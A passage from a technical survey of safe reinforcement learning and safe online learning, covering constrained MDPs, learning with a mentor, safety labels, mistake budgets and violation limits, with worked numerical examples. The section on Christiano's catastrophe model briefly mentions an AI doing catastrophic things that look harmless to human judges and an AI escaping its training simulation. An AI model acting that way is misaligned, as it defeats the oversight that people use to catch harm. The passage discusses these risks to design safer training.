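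Zuo and Stradi prove that no safe learner can avoid either term. Their proof for the second term uses two low-loss actions, one with margin ρ and one over the limit, and swaps their costs between two worlds. A policy that is safe in both worlds can choose these actions with a total probability of only about s/ρ. Each reading from them gives information of order ρ², so the learner gains only about s·ρ per episode and needs about 1/(sρ) episodes to tell the worlds apart, or 1,000 episodes in the example above. Each episode in the proof has a single step, so the second term would remain even if actions had no later effects.

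A limit on expected total cost might allow the robot to enter the cold store occasionally. A step-wise constraint rules this out by limiting the expected cost of each action separately. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) define safety by working backwards from the end of the episode. An action is safe if its own cost is within the limit and every state it can lead to has a safe action. If the door locks, entering is unsafe except near the end of the episode, when too little time is left for the robot to freeze.

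Rare traps take many attempts to find. Zuo and colleagues measure the difficulty as 1/gap² for an action whose own cost exceeds the limit by some gap. If an action is unsafe only because of where it leads, they divide the trap's difficulty by the probability of reaching it. Suppose the cold store's door jams on 1 per cent of attempts to leave, being frozen costs 1 and the limit is 0.5. The difficulty is 1/0.5² = 4 for being frozen, 4/0.01 = 400 for trying to leave and 4 for staying. Adding the last two gives 404 for entering. If the door jams only once in a thousand attempts, the difficulty for entering rises to 4,004.

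Their method's regret over K episodes has one main term that grows with the difficulty of finding unsafe actions and another that grows with the variance of reward under safe policies. They prove that both dependences are unavoidable. Because of the second term, safety limits can help the learner. If the limits exclude all actions with unpredictable rewards, the learner needs much less data to find the best remaining policy.

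But this learner finds out that entering the store is unsafe by entering it. The method limits the total violation to order √K but doesn't prevent violations. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, Wei, Liu and Ying (2023) prove that a learner with no known safe actions can't improve on this rate in general. Their own method assumes that every state has a safe action, even if the learner doesn't know which one. This assumption excludes traps such as the locked store. Zuo and colleagues require only that some safe policy exists from the starting state.

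### Why some results find almost no extra cost

Results on how much data a constraint adds seem to contradict each other. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, study a learner that must find a policy within ε of the best one. If the final policy has to meet the cost limit exactly, they prove that the number of samples is of order

S·A·H⁵/(ζ²·ε²),

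up to logarithms, and that no method can do better. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ζ is the largest margin that any policy has, and H is 1/(1−γ) for a discount factor γ. If the policy may exceed the limit by ε, the rate is only S·A·H³/ε², as *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) records in a comparison of earlier results.

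Requiring exact feasibility therefore multiplies the number of samples by (H/ζ)². If the cost per step is at most 1, the total cost is at most H, so ζ/H is the margin as a share of the highest possible cost. A margin of 10 per cent of that maximum multiplies the number of samples by 100.

The factor arises because the learner has to allow for estimation error. If it may misjudge a policy's cost by e, it has to aim for a limit stricter by e. It can gain that much room by mixing in the policy with the largest margin at a weight of e/ζ, which can reduce the total reward by up to H·e/ζ. To keep this loss below ε, the learner has to make e smaller than ε by a factor of H/ζ, which takes (H/ζ)² times as many samples.

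This bound applies to a learner that can sample any state and action, including unsafe ones, and only the final policy has to meet the limit, so the bound does not measure the cost of safe exploration. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) obtains the same two rates, with H as the length of an episode, for a learner that has to move through the system step by step. That learner may also violate the limit while learning.

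Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, require every exploratory episode to meet a limit on expected cost. Their learner starts with a safe policy that has a known margin κ. It explores without seeing rewards and must then find a good policy for whatever reward it is given. They report that the number of episodes needed matches the best result without constraints, up to constant factors.

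Those constant factors include the margins. If only exploration has to be safe, their bound is of order

(H·S²·A/Δ²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²),

where Δ is the largest margin that any policy has under the exploration limit, with total cost scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The table shows how much the requirements multiply the bounds when ε is small.

| What must meet the limit | Factor for a 10% margin | Factor for a 1% margin |
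|---|---|---|
| The final policy, to within ε | 1 | 1 |
| The final policy, exactly | 100 | 10,000 |
| Every exploratory episode | 100 | 10,000 |
| Every exploratory episode, and the final policy exactly | 10,000 | 100 million |

The bottom two rows are upper bounds from Huang and colleagues, so the learner may need fewer samples. The increase due to safety is small only if the margins are large or are held fixed while ε shrinks. The unconstrained task is also demanding, because the learner must already explore the whole system to prepare for every possible reward.

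A limit on expected cost makes this exploration possible. With a margin of 0.1 and a total cost of at most 1, the learner could run any policy in at least a tenth of the episodes and the known safe policy in the rest. Huang and colleagues use such mixtures to prove that once the learner has little uncertainty about the policies it can certify, it can't have much about the others. For κ = 0.1, the uncertainty about any policy is at most 40 times the threshold at which exploration stops. This argument fails under a step-wise constraint that must always hold, because the robot then can't enter the cold store even once in a thousand episodes.

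In some systems, safe behaviour also provides information. The linear quadratic regulator is a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the input, and the cost is quadratic. Schiffer and Janson (2025) study a version with safety constraints in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*. They obtain regret of order √T against the best truncated linear controller, which follows a linear rule except where it must correct the input for safety. Their more general 2024 paper with the same main title obtained regret of order T^(2/3).

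A safety correction to the controller's input can help the learner identify the system, as an example with one state variable shows. Suppose x′ = a·x + b·u plus noise, and the controller always uses u = −0.5x. The learner then sees only x′ = (a − 0.5b)·x plus noise. The pairs a = 1, b = 1 and a = 0.8, b = 0.6 both give a slope of 0.5, so no amount of this data can distinguish them. Now suppose the safety limit requires an input of −3 instead of −2 at x = 4. The expected next state is then 1 for the first pair and 1.4 for the second, so the learner can distinguish them from repeated readings at that state.

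The best safe controller has to make a similar correction, so this information need not add regret. The benefit depends on the system having only a few unknown parameters, so that every reading helps to estimate them. It also depends on noise that keeps pushing the system towards its limits. If the system never comes near its limits, the controller stays linear and the learner has to vary its inputs deliberately to get the information.

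## Learning about danger from someone else

The robot outside the cold store could stop waiting if someone told it which kind of door it faced. Such help lets a learner find out about an action without taking it. The burden of learning safely then depends largely on how many questions someone has to answer.

### A mentor and a product of chances

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues study a learner that sees an input x in each round and either picks an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y causes no catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs over all rounds, which is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

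A small risk repeated every round lowers the product of the per-round chances of avoiding catastrophe much more than it lowers their average. With a risk of 0.1 per cent per round, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds is only 37 per cent. Keeping that chance at 95 per cent requires a risk of about 0.005 per cent per round.

Regret compares the learner's product with that of the mentor, whose policy is π:

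Regret(T) = Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, π(xₜ)) − Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

Plaut and colleagues also use a version that takes the logarithm of each product first. They want both the expected total regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks to fall to zero as T grows. Total regret can shrink as T grows because the learner knows T and acts more carefully in a longer run.

If the mentor never causes a catastrophe, expected regret is the probability that the learner causes one, so it plays the role of δ in per-round safety. Requiring low regret is looser in one respect, because the learner may take slightly risky actions as long as the total risk stays very small. If the mentor is careless, a learner with low regret may still cause catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

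The learner never observes the payoffs, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. Everything it learns comes from the mentor's answers. To apply an answer to a new input, it relies on an assumption called local generalization:

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Copying what the mentor did for a similar input x′ is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do for x. Suppose the mentor has said how to treat a patient with a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, and the next patient's spot measures 3 mm. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, giving the same treatment adds at most 0.01 to the risk.

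The assumption resembles the slope limit in SafeOpt, except that the learner doesn't need to know L. However, it must know the exact distances between inputs, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues call such detection a major open problem.

### Why similarity is not enough

Local generalization alone doesn't make it safe to ask rarely. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, even a learner with a perfectly safe mentor must either keep asking in a fixed share of rounds or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. This holds even when the inputs are uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner knows L and every input in advance. The proof constructs a problem in four steps.

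1. Divide the interval into f equal sections. In each section, a separate coin toss decides which of two actions is right.
2. The right action has payoff 1. The wrong action also has payoff 1 at the ends of the section, but its payoff falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. Both actions are harmless at the ends, so an answer in one section gives no information about the next.
3. A learner that asks g questions gets information about at most g sections. Elsewhere it can only guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time.
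4. Choose f = √(g·T). If g grows more slowly than T, most sections then contain no question, but there are still few enough sections for the wrong actions to carry a substantial total risk.

For example, suppose the learner asks 100 questions in a million rounds and L = 1. There are then 10,000 sections, and at least 9,900 of them contain no question. The learner acts wrongly in about 495,000 rounds, with an average risk of catastrophe of 0.000025 in each, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million. With a million sections, each wrong action would carry so little risk that this chance would be about 88 per cent.

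In this construction, the mentor's policy can assign any combination of actions to the f sections. The class of possible mentor policies therefore has VC dimension f, which grows without limit as the run gets longer.

### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity, a learner needs to ask fewer and fewer questions per round. Plaut and colleagues prove this for classes with finite Littlestone dimension, where an adversary may choose the inputs, and for classes with finite VC dimension when the inputs are smooth. Smooth means that the adversary chooses only a distribution for each input and can't concentrate it too much. With smoothness σ = 0.1, for instance, no set of inputs can be more than ten times as likely as under the uniform distribution.

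The algorithm combines an ordinary learning method with a check for unfamiliar inputs.

1. The learner gives a weight to each policy in a finite set that approximates the class. In each round it draws a policy at random according to the weights, and that policy proposes an action.
2. In a small random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently.
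3. It also asks whenever it has no stored input within distance r for which the mentor chose the proposed action. It then follows the mentor and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the check limits the harm from each one. When the learner makes a mistake, it takes an action that the mentor chose for an input at most r away, which adds at most L·r to the risk. Total regret is therefore at most L·r times the number of mistakes. The check also can't trigger too many questions. When it triggers one and the proposed action matches the mentor's choice, the new input is more than r away from every stored input with that action, and only a limited number of such inputs fit into a bounded space.

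In the later paper, Plaut and colleagues show that any good method for ordinary online learning can replace the weighting scheme. If a method makes at most d mistakes when it sees every correct answer, a learner using it that asks in a random tenth of rounds makes at most 10d mistakes on average. The table applies the bounds from both papers to inputs between 0 and 1, two actions, L = 1 and a class with Littlestone dimension 1. It leaves out questions about unfamiliar inputs, which are fewer than the random ones here.

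| Rounds | Random questions, original method | Added risk of catastrophe, at most | Random questions, later method | Added risk of catastrophe, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10% of rounds | 30% | 3.2% of rounds | 3.2% |
| 10⁹ | 3.2% | 4.3% | 0.56% | 0.56% |
| 10¹² | 1% | 0.57% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Even the better method asks about 32,000 random questions in a million rounds.

### Where the richness of the class now enters

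The Littlestone or VC dimension limits the number of mistakes, and the eluder dimension and the star number don't appear in the bounds. A class of functions that each have a single exception therefore counts as simple, although it can force a KWIK learner to abstain in every situation. Local generalization explains the difference, because it rules out a deadly exception right next to inputs that the mentor treats as harmless. A learner that misses an exception among familiar inputs thus takes only a small risk.

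Thresholds are the clearest example. On a continuous range of doses their Littlestone dimension is infinite, so an adversary can keep forcing mistakes, but the mistakes fall ever closer to the threshold, where they do little harm. Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm for one-dimensional inputs. It divides the range into short intervals, asks one question in each, and halves an interval after a set number of rounds so that small risks there can't keep accumulating. If the starting intervals have length 1/g, its regret for thresholds is at most 4LT/g², and it asks at most 5g questions for inputs between 0 and 1. With L = 1, a million rounds and g = 20,000, it asks at most 100,000 questions and adds at most 1 per cent risk, whatever order the inputs arrive in.

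A rich problem still requires many questions if its inputs are unlike one another. If each of the pharmacy's 1,000 drug combinations is more than r away from all the others, the learner has to ask about every one. More generally, the number of regions of size r in a space with n dimensions grows like (1/r)ⁿ. For the class in the table, the later method's bound on the added risk is T^(−1/(2n+2)). This bound falls to 1 per cent after 10⁸ rounds with one-dimensional inputs, and after 10⁴⁴ rounds with ten-dimensional inputs.

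The guarantee fails without local generalization. Suppose the payoff is 1 when the learner does what the mentor would do and 0 otherwise, so that any mistake is fatal. Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner that asks few questions then cannot, in general, avoid catastrophe, even with finite VC dimension and smooth inputs. They leave open whether finite VC dimension is enough when local generalization holds but an adversary chooses the inputs exactly.

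### Help when mistakes are permanent

The learner in this model only has to avoid catastrophe, and it might do that without achieving anything. Plaut and colleagues show that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in systems where actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the learner. This result assumes local generalization for the system's dynamics, which means that in any state, copying the mentor's action from a similar state leads to nearly the same distribution of next states as taking the mentor's action for the current state.

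Regret in reward is provably at most T+1 times the bound on the total added risk. The learner never sees the payoffs, so the bound on added risk holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including one that measures how much each action raises the chance of ending up in worse states than the mentor would. Ending up in a worse state can lose at most 1 in each remaining round, so the factor is about T. With an added risk of 0.032 over a million rounds, the learner loses at most about 32,000 in total, or 0.032 per round. If the total added risk didn't fall to zero as T grew, the bound on regret would grow in proportion to T.

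Regret is always measured against the mentor, so if the mentor never enters the cold store, the robot can stay in the corridor forever and have none. Kosoy proved in 2019 that a learner can do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result assumes finitely many states and hypotheses, whereas Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states.

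### Safety labels between episodes

A mentor has to be available in the middle of a task, but in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022), the learner can ask only between episodes. In the paper's main example, the owner of a cleaning robot labels actions, such as rolling over an electrical cord, as safe or unsafe.

The learner may ask about any action in any state it has already observed, including actions it didn't take. It needs to ask about actions it hasn't certified as safe, because a yes-or-no label on a certified action can never shrink the version space. For example, the robot can stop at the top of the stairs and find out later whether rolling forward would have been safe. The learner needs a policy it knows to be safe, such as not moving, and a class of safety rules that contains the true one.

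SABRE, the method of Bennett and colleagues, deliberately seeks out the most informative states. A simpler method would pursue reward, fall back on the safe policy whenever the remaining rules disagree about an action, and ask about that action later. But this simpler learner might rarely visit the most informative states, so it is hard to guarantee how quickly the disagreement shrinks.

1. It fixes the set of policies that every remaining rule certifies as safe.
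2. Within that set, it trains a policy whose only reward comes from reaching states where the remaining rules disagree about some action.
3. It runs this policy for a batch of episodes and asks for labels only where the rules still disagree.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no policy in the fixed set is likely to reach such states, and then returns to step 1 with a larger set.
5. After as many repetitions of the whole process as there are steps in an episode, it trains a certified policy on the real reward.

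Each repetition extends what the learner knows by about one step of any safe policy, so episodes of H steps require H repetitions. Because the labels are exact, SABRE is certain never to take an unsafe action during training, as long as the class of rules contains the true one. With high probability, the final policy is within ε of the best safe policy.

Step 3 comes from active learning, the study of learners that choose which labels to request. The analysis also uses the disagreement coefficient, from the same field, which divides how often nearly correct rules disagree with one another by how often each can be wrong. If all doses are equally likely, the thresholds that misclassify at most 1 per cent of doses disagree on about 2 per cent of them, so the coefficient is 2. If 1,000 drug combinations are equally likely and all harmless, a rule that labels a single combination harmful is wrong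 only about that one, but together these rules disagree about all 1,000, so the coefficient is 1,000. In both examples the coefficient equals the star number.

SABRE's bound on the number of labels grows with the square of this coefficient and in proportion to the VC dimension. It grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, whereas the bound on the number of episodes grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore doubles the bound on labels but multiplies the bound on episodes by at least 100.

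Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small artificial task with five steps per episode, in which the agent learns more about safety from a low-reward route than from a high-reward one. Over 7,000 episodes, SABRE reached a nearly optimal return without taking an unsafe action and asked for labels on about 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it encountered. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm ended with a similar return but took many unsafe actions. The task favours SABRE by design, and the class of candidate safety rules contained the true one. Bennett and colleagues consider the need for such a class a major limitation.

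### Looking for catastrophes in advance

Someone who can judge imagined situations can help before the learner acts. The post *Online Learning 2*, which presents an idea of Jessica Taylor's, builds on AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's model of learning with catastrophes. In this model, a judge can say whether any record of observations and actions is catastrophic, even if the events never happened. The learner can't consult the judge while acting, and a single real catastrophe counts as failure.

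With unlimited access to the judge, safe learning is straightforward in principle. Before each episode, the training procedure searches every possible environment for one where the current learner would cause a catastrophe. If it finds one, the learner trains on that case with a penalty, and the search starts again. The number of corrections is limited by how quickly the learner could learn to avoid catastrophes if it were free to make mistakes.

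The difficulty is finding the dangerous cases. A pharmacy learner that dispenses everything needs only one correction, but someone may have to examine all 1,000 combinations to find the dangerous one. No patient comes to harm, but someone still has to do all the checking that a cautious learner would have done. Christiano proposes adversarial training as a shortcut, in which a second system learns to find situations that make the first one fail. The guarantee then depends on how well the second system finds those situations.

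The judge may also miss harm. A powerful AI system could do something catastrophic that looks inoffensive to a human, so Christiano argues that the judge should be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training. The judge must assess the learner's decisions and not just the outcomes. The model requires a policy that is safe in every environment, and no such policy would exist if the learner were blamed for disasters it could not prevent.

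Taylor's version makes the cost of rare catastrophes explicit in a bandit problem. During training, the learner may pick catastrophic arms because the consequences are simulated or human overseers merely evaluate them. It then has to choose one arm for real use. An arm's payoff is its reward minus C/τ, where C is its catastrophic risk and τ is the risk tolerance. If τ is one in a million, a certain catastrophe outweighs a million units of reward. With K arms and rewards of at most b, a standard method that samples ordinary situations needs a number of steps of order

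K · (b + 1/τ)² · ln(1/δ)/ε²

to find an arm within ε of the best with probability 1−δ. The number is huge because dangerous situations may hardly ever come up in ordinary samples.

Taylor's learner also samples from a guess at where each arm is dangerous. Let q(x) be the true distribution of situations in which an arm causes a catastrophe, and q̂(x) the learner's guess. The guess must contain a grain of truth, in the sense that q̂(x) ≥ q(x)/a for every situation x and a known constant a. If the real danger is one situation and the guess spreads its weight evenly over ten that include it, a is 10. The learner corrects for the biased sampling and caps the penalty for any one sample. *Online Learning 2* proves that the cap doesn't change the expected payoff of any arm that comes out close to the best. The number of steps is then of order

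K · (b + a(b + ε))² · ln(1/δ)/ε².

For K = 10, b = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, τ = 10⁻⁶ and a = 10, the number falls from about 3 × 10¹⁵ to about 430,000, ignoring constants. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because one could check an arm by testing it repeatedly, which needs a number of tests proportional to 1/τ rather than 1/τ², as noted in the discussion under the post. But that is still a million tests, and the new bound doesn't depend on τ.

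The number a now measures how much the learner doesn't know about the danger. A pharmacy with no idea which of its 1,000 combinations is dangerous can spread its guess evenly across them, but then a is 1,000. If the guess gives no weight to the real danger, no finite a is valid and the guarantee no longer holds. *Online Learning 2* acknowledges that it may be very difficult to find a guess with a grain of truth for every arm and every situation. The learner must also know how often each situation will occur in use, and at least one arm must be free of risk. Failures during training would also no longer be harmless if an AI system could escape its simulation.

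### When nobody can help

Liaw and Plaut study a learner with no mentor, judge or labels. In each round it sees an input and either abstains or commits (follows a policy it already has). Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and reveals nothing. Committing gives a noisy reward whose mean is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

Liaw and Plaut let the learner take limited losses, which avoids the linear regret that such an uninformative fallback can cause. They assume that the inputs are drawn independently from one unknown distribution, that the mean reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that this mean reward is positive at one known point, the origin. The origin represents a completely familiar situation, and an input's distance from it measures how unfamiliar the input is.

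The learner always abstains on inputs further than ln T from the origin, where T is the number of rounds. It divides the region inside that distance into small cubes and commits in each one until the evidence shows that committing there is harmful. It therefore commits on any input in the region that might be safe, not only on those it can certify as safe. The slope limit L bounds the damage from each commitment. With L = 1 and a million rounds, the edge of the region is about 14 from the origin, so no commitment inside the region has an expected loss much above 14.

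With n-dimensional inputs and noise level σ, expected regret is of order

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T).

The first term is the reward lost while learning inside the region. If we ignore constants and set L + σ² = 1, it exceeds T until T reaches about 24 million for n = 1 and about 10²⁰ for n = 2. The second term is the reward the learner may give up by abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. It vanishes quickly if such inputs are very rare, as under a normal distribution. But if the probability of an input beyond distance r falls only as 1/r, the learner still abstains in about 7 per cent of a million rounds and 3.6 per cent of 10¹² rounds.

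Some such loss is unavoidable. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the origin, and committing gives a reward of either 1 on every input or 1 − L·T on every input. Committing once may then lose about as much as the learner could earn in a whole run, while never committing may give up a reward of 1 in every round. Liaw and Plaut prove that regret must grow in proportion to T in this case.

Liaw and Plaut's model doesn't include harm that can never be repaired. A loss of a million wipes out everything the learner could earn in a million rounds, but over 10¹² rounds it has almost no effect on the average. They acknowledge this and suggest that states with no escape, like the frozen robot's, may be a better model of catastrophe.

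## What changes when some violations are allowed

Liaw and Plaut's learner doesn't need help because it is allowed limited losses. Tolerating some harm can make learning much easier in other settings too. How much easier depends on what the guarantee limits: the number of mistakes, their total size, the share of rounds with mistakes, or the number of times the learner uses an unsafe option.

### A fixed number of mistakes

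Sayedi and colleagues study a learner that can abstain and is allowed at most k mistakes. Both taking an unsafe action and wrongly calling a safe situation unsafe count as mistakes, so the learner takes at most k unsafe actions. With k = 0 this is the KWIK model, in which a learner with |H| possible rules may have to abstain |H|−1 times. The learner sees the correct label after every round, including rounds in which it acted.

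The problem resembles a well-known puzzle in which someone wants to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, using as few drops as possible. With one egg, they have to go up floor by floor. With two, they can take large steps until the first egg breaks, then use the second to go up floor by floor from the last success. In a building with 1,000 floors, steps of 45, 44, 43 and so on give the answer within 45 drops.

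A learner that is allowed one mistake can follow the same plan. In the dose-limit example, with possible limits from 1 to 1,000 mg, suppose the first prescription is for 46 mg. Of the 1,000 rules, 45 make that dose unsafe. If the learner gives the dose and it is unsafe, those 45 rules remain, no further mistakes are allowed, and the learner may have to abstain 44 more times. If it abstains and the dose turns out to be safe, it eliminates 45 rules and is still allowed one mistake. In general, the learner should act when a mistake would leave so few rules that it could avoid further mistakes without abstaining too often, and abstain when learning the answer would eliminate many rules.

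Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that, for any finite class, a learner can keep the number of rounds in which it abstains or errs to at most the largest t for which

C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k+1) ≤ |H|,

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from t. Dose limits reach this bound exactly. For |H| = 1,000 and k = 0, the condition is 1 + t ≤ 1,000, so t is 999. For k = 1, the sum is 991 at t = 44 and 1,036 at t = 45. For k = 2, it is 988 at t = 18 and 1,160 at t = 19. An earlier and simpler bound from Sayedi and colleagues, (k+1)·|H|^(1/(k+1)), gives 63 for k = 1 and 30 for k = 2.

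| Mistakes allowed | Dose limits, 1,000 rules | One danger among 999 drug combinations, 1,000 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999 |
| 1 | 44 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

The entries are values of the extended Littlestone dimension, which Zhang and Chaudhuri define for any class and any k. It is the largest total of abstentions and mistakes an adversary can force on a deterministic learner that makes at most k mistakes. Their optimal algorithm computes how large this dimension could still be after each of its three possible answers (safe, unsafe or "I don't know") and gives the answer with the smallest value. Once k reaches the ordinary Littlestone dimension, the learner no longer needs to abstain.

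Allowing one more mistake can greatly reduce how often a learner must abstain, or not reduce it at all. If a pharmacy has an unlimited supply of new drug combinations and up to two are dangerous, a learner allowed one mistake can still have to abstain any number of times, while a learner allowed two never has to abstain.

The budget k must also cover situations where even the best rule in the class is wrong. Suppose there are up to l of them. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that if k < l, there is no limit on how many abstentions a learner may need, even when the class contains only one rule. If k ≥ l, their bound on abstentions is e·(k+1)·|H|^(1/(k+1−l)). With 1,000 rules, k = 2 and one exception, that is about 258 abstentions, compared with 18 when some rule is exactly right.

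Mistake budgets suit harms that people notice quickly and can repair one at a time, such as a fraudulent card payment that the bank refunds. They are a poor fit for the dosing example, because even one permitted mistake could kill a patient.

### A limit on the total violation

Much work on online learning limits only the sum of the constraint values f⋆(aₜ, xₜ) over the whole run, which the literature calls a long-term constraint. Sridharan and Yoo show how much this simplifies their general method. The learner plays whatever the learning oracle proposes from the possibly safe set, with no mapping to certified actions. Vκ, which measured the loss from playing certified actions beyond what their information was worth, therefore disappears. With probability at least 1−2δ, regret is at most L, the learning oracle's own regret, and

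Σₜ f⋆(aₜ, xₜ) ≤ min over α of [αT + 20·R·E(α)/α],

where R is the regression error and E the eluder dimension. The reason is that some remaining rule calls each proposed action safe. The true constraint value can exceed that rule's value by at most the width, and the eluder dimension limits the sum of the widths. With R = 10 and E = 20, the bound is about 126,000 over a million rounds, or 0.13 per round on a scale where the worst violation is 1.

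A learner that is allowed some violations can leave a zero action that gives no information, while a learner under per-round safety can't. But a rich hypothesis class can now lead to unsafe actions. Suppose the highest safe dose is 1 mg and prescriptions arrive in descending order from 1,000 mg, in 1 mg steps. Each dose is still possibly safe when it arrives, because the earlier reports show only that higher doses are unsafe. A learner that gives every possibly safe dose therefore gives 999 unsafe ones. The same class can force a cautious learner to abstain 999 times.

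A signed sum can also hide harm. Suppose the toxicity limit is 10, one patient receives a dose with toxicity 15, and the next receives one with toxicity 5. The constraint values are +5 and −5, so the total violation is zero, although the first dose poisoned a patient. Sridharan and Yoo state their lemma for the signed sum, but because widths are never negative, their method gives the same bound when one sums only the violations in rounds over the limit.

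Such cancellation occurs in practice in constrained Markov decision processes. Primal-dual methods, a popular class of algorithms, penalize cost, raising the penalty after a policy exceeds the limit and lowering it after a policy stays below. The policies can swing back and forth across the limit indefinitely, even though their average converges. Müller, Alatur and colleagues point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) that driving very carefully in one episode doesn't make up for crashing into a wall in the one before.

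Their method adds terms that damp the swings, and they measure it by strong regret, which adds up the excess only from episodes over the limit. It is the first efficient primal-dual method proven to have strong regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, though the proven rate, K^0.93, is only slightly slower. If strong regret is of order K^a, at most about K^a/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. For ε = 0.1 and a = 0.93, this bound is larger than K itself until K reaches about 10¹⁴, ignoring constants. Methods based on linear programming achieve a = 0.5, which leaves at most about 10,000 such episodes in a million, but they are harder to scale up.

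Müller and colleagues also ran simulations on small random problems in which reward conflicted with the constraint. The standard algorithm kept violating the constraint, while the damped version's swings died down. They tuned the settings by hand, because it would have taken very many episodes to see a benefit with the theorem's settings.

Signed totals suit quantities that add up over time, such as a monthly energy budget or an emissions quota. When each excess does its own damage, only the rounds over the limit should count. Even strong regret is computed from a policy's expected cost over an episode, so averaging can still hide rare disasters.

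### Many small violations

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, also don't let good rounds offset bad ones. They add up the reward lost in rounds that do worse than the best safe action and, separately, the excess in rounds that break a limit. Their method is optimistic about both reward and safety, so in each round it considers every action that might be safe and plays the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate. It needs no known safe action, so its bounds don't include the safety margin, which multiplied the regret of cautious methods.

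The best safe action lies at a corner where several limits meet. Under a mild condition on this corner, the learner soon finds out which limits matter, because every other combination of limits leads to an action that is clearly worse or clearly unsafe. It can't determine exactly where the limits lie, so it plays slightly beyond the true corner, where the reward is at least as high as that of the best safe action. The reward lost over T rounds therefore grows only like (log T)², while the total amount by which the learner exceeds the limits is of order d√T, up to logarithms. The excess per round shrinks, but the learner may be slightly over a limit in almost every round.

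A lower bound shows that no method can keep both totals logarithmic. Suppose action x between 0 and 1 has reward x and is safe if a·x ≤ 1/4, where a is either 0.4995 or 0.5005. The largest safe action is about 0.5005 or 0.4995, respectively. With noise of standard deviation 1, even a million readings aren't enough to reliably distinguish the two cases. An action of 0.5 or more exceeds the limit by at least 0.00025 in one case, and an action below 0.5 loses at least 0.0005 of reward in the other. If the two values of a are about 1/√T apart, these amounts add up to order √T over T rounds in at least one case.

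The difficulty is locating a corner exactly, since the other corners in this problem are easy to reject. Learners that never break a limit face the same difficulty, and they must lose reward of order √T on some such problem, even with a large safety margin. The difficulty disappears if the learner chooses from a finite list of actions, because it no longer has to locate a corner exactly. Both totals can then grow like (log T)².

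Chen and colleagues compared their doubly optimistic method with a cautious one over 10,000 rounds of a problem with two variables, in which the best safe action earned 2 per round. The cautious method never broke the limit but earned over 7,000 less than the best safe action would have. The doubly optimistic method lost almost nothing relative to that action, but exceeded the limit of 0.5 by a total of about 800, or 0.08 per round on average. Excesses above 0.05 had almost stopped after about 5,000 rounds.

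Chen and colleagues defend small violations by arguing that many limits aren't sharp. In a drug trial, a slightly larger drop in a liver-function score has almost the same effect on the patient, and engineers often design components with a wide safety factor. The argument fails where harm rises sharply at the limit. If a bridge collapses at any load above 10 tonnes, a learner that settles at 10.01 tonnes will make it collapse, even though the total excess is tiny.

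### A permitted share of errors

Baharav and colleagues model a hospital that can either test a patient or predict illness from the patient's features, using a logistic risk model with unknown weights. With probability at least 1−δ, the share of patients the hospital has misclassified so far never exceeds α. With α = 0.05, this guarantee allows no errors among the first 19 patients but up to 50 among the first 1,000.

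If the hospital knew the weights and how common each kind of patient is, it could test the patients whose risk of illness is close to one half and predict the rest. This baseline tests a share p⋆ of patients and keeps the expected error rate at α. SCOUT, the method of Baharav and colleagues, has to learn the weights and the mix of patients as it goes.

1. It uses the features of patients in odd-numbered rounds to estimate the mix of patients.
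2. It uses the test results from even-numbered rounds to estimate the weights.
3. From both it calculates which patients are too uncertain to leave untested, and widens that range to allow for estimation error.
4. It tests a new patient who falls within the range and predicts otherwise.

With high probability, SCOUT tests every patient the baseline would test. Over T patients, the expected number of extra tests is of order

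√(d·T·log(T/δ)/(p⋆·λ₀)),

apart from a fixed initial term and a factor for how unevenly patients' features are distributed. Here d is the number of features and λ₀ measures how varied the tested patients are. A small p⋆ makes learning harder, because the baseline then needs few tests and SCOUT gets few labels if it behaves similarly.

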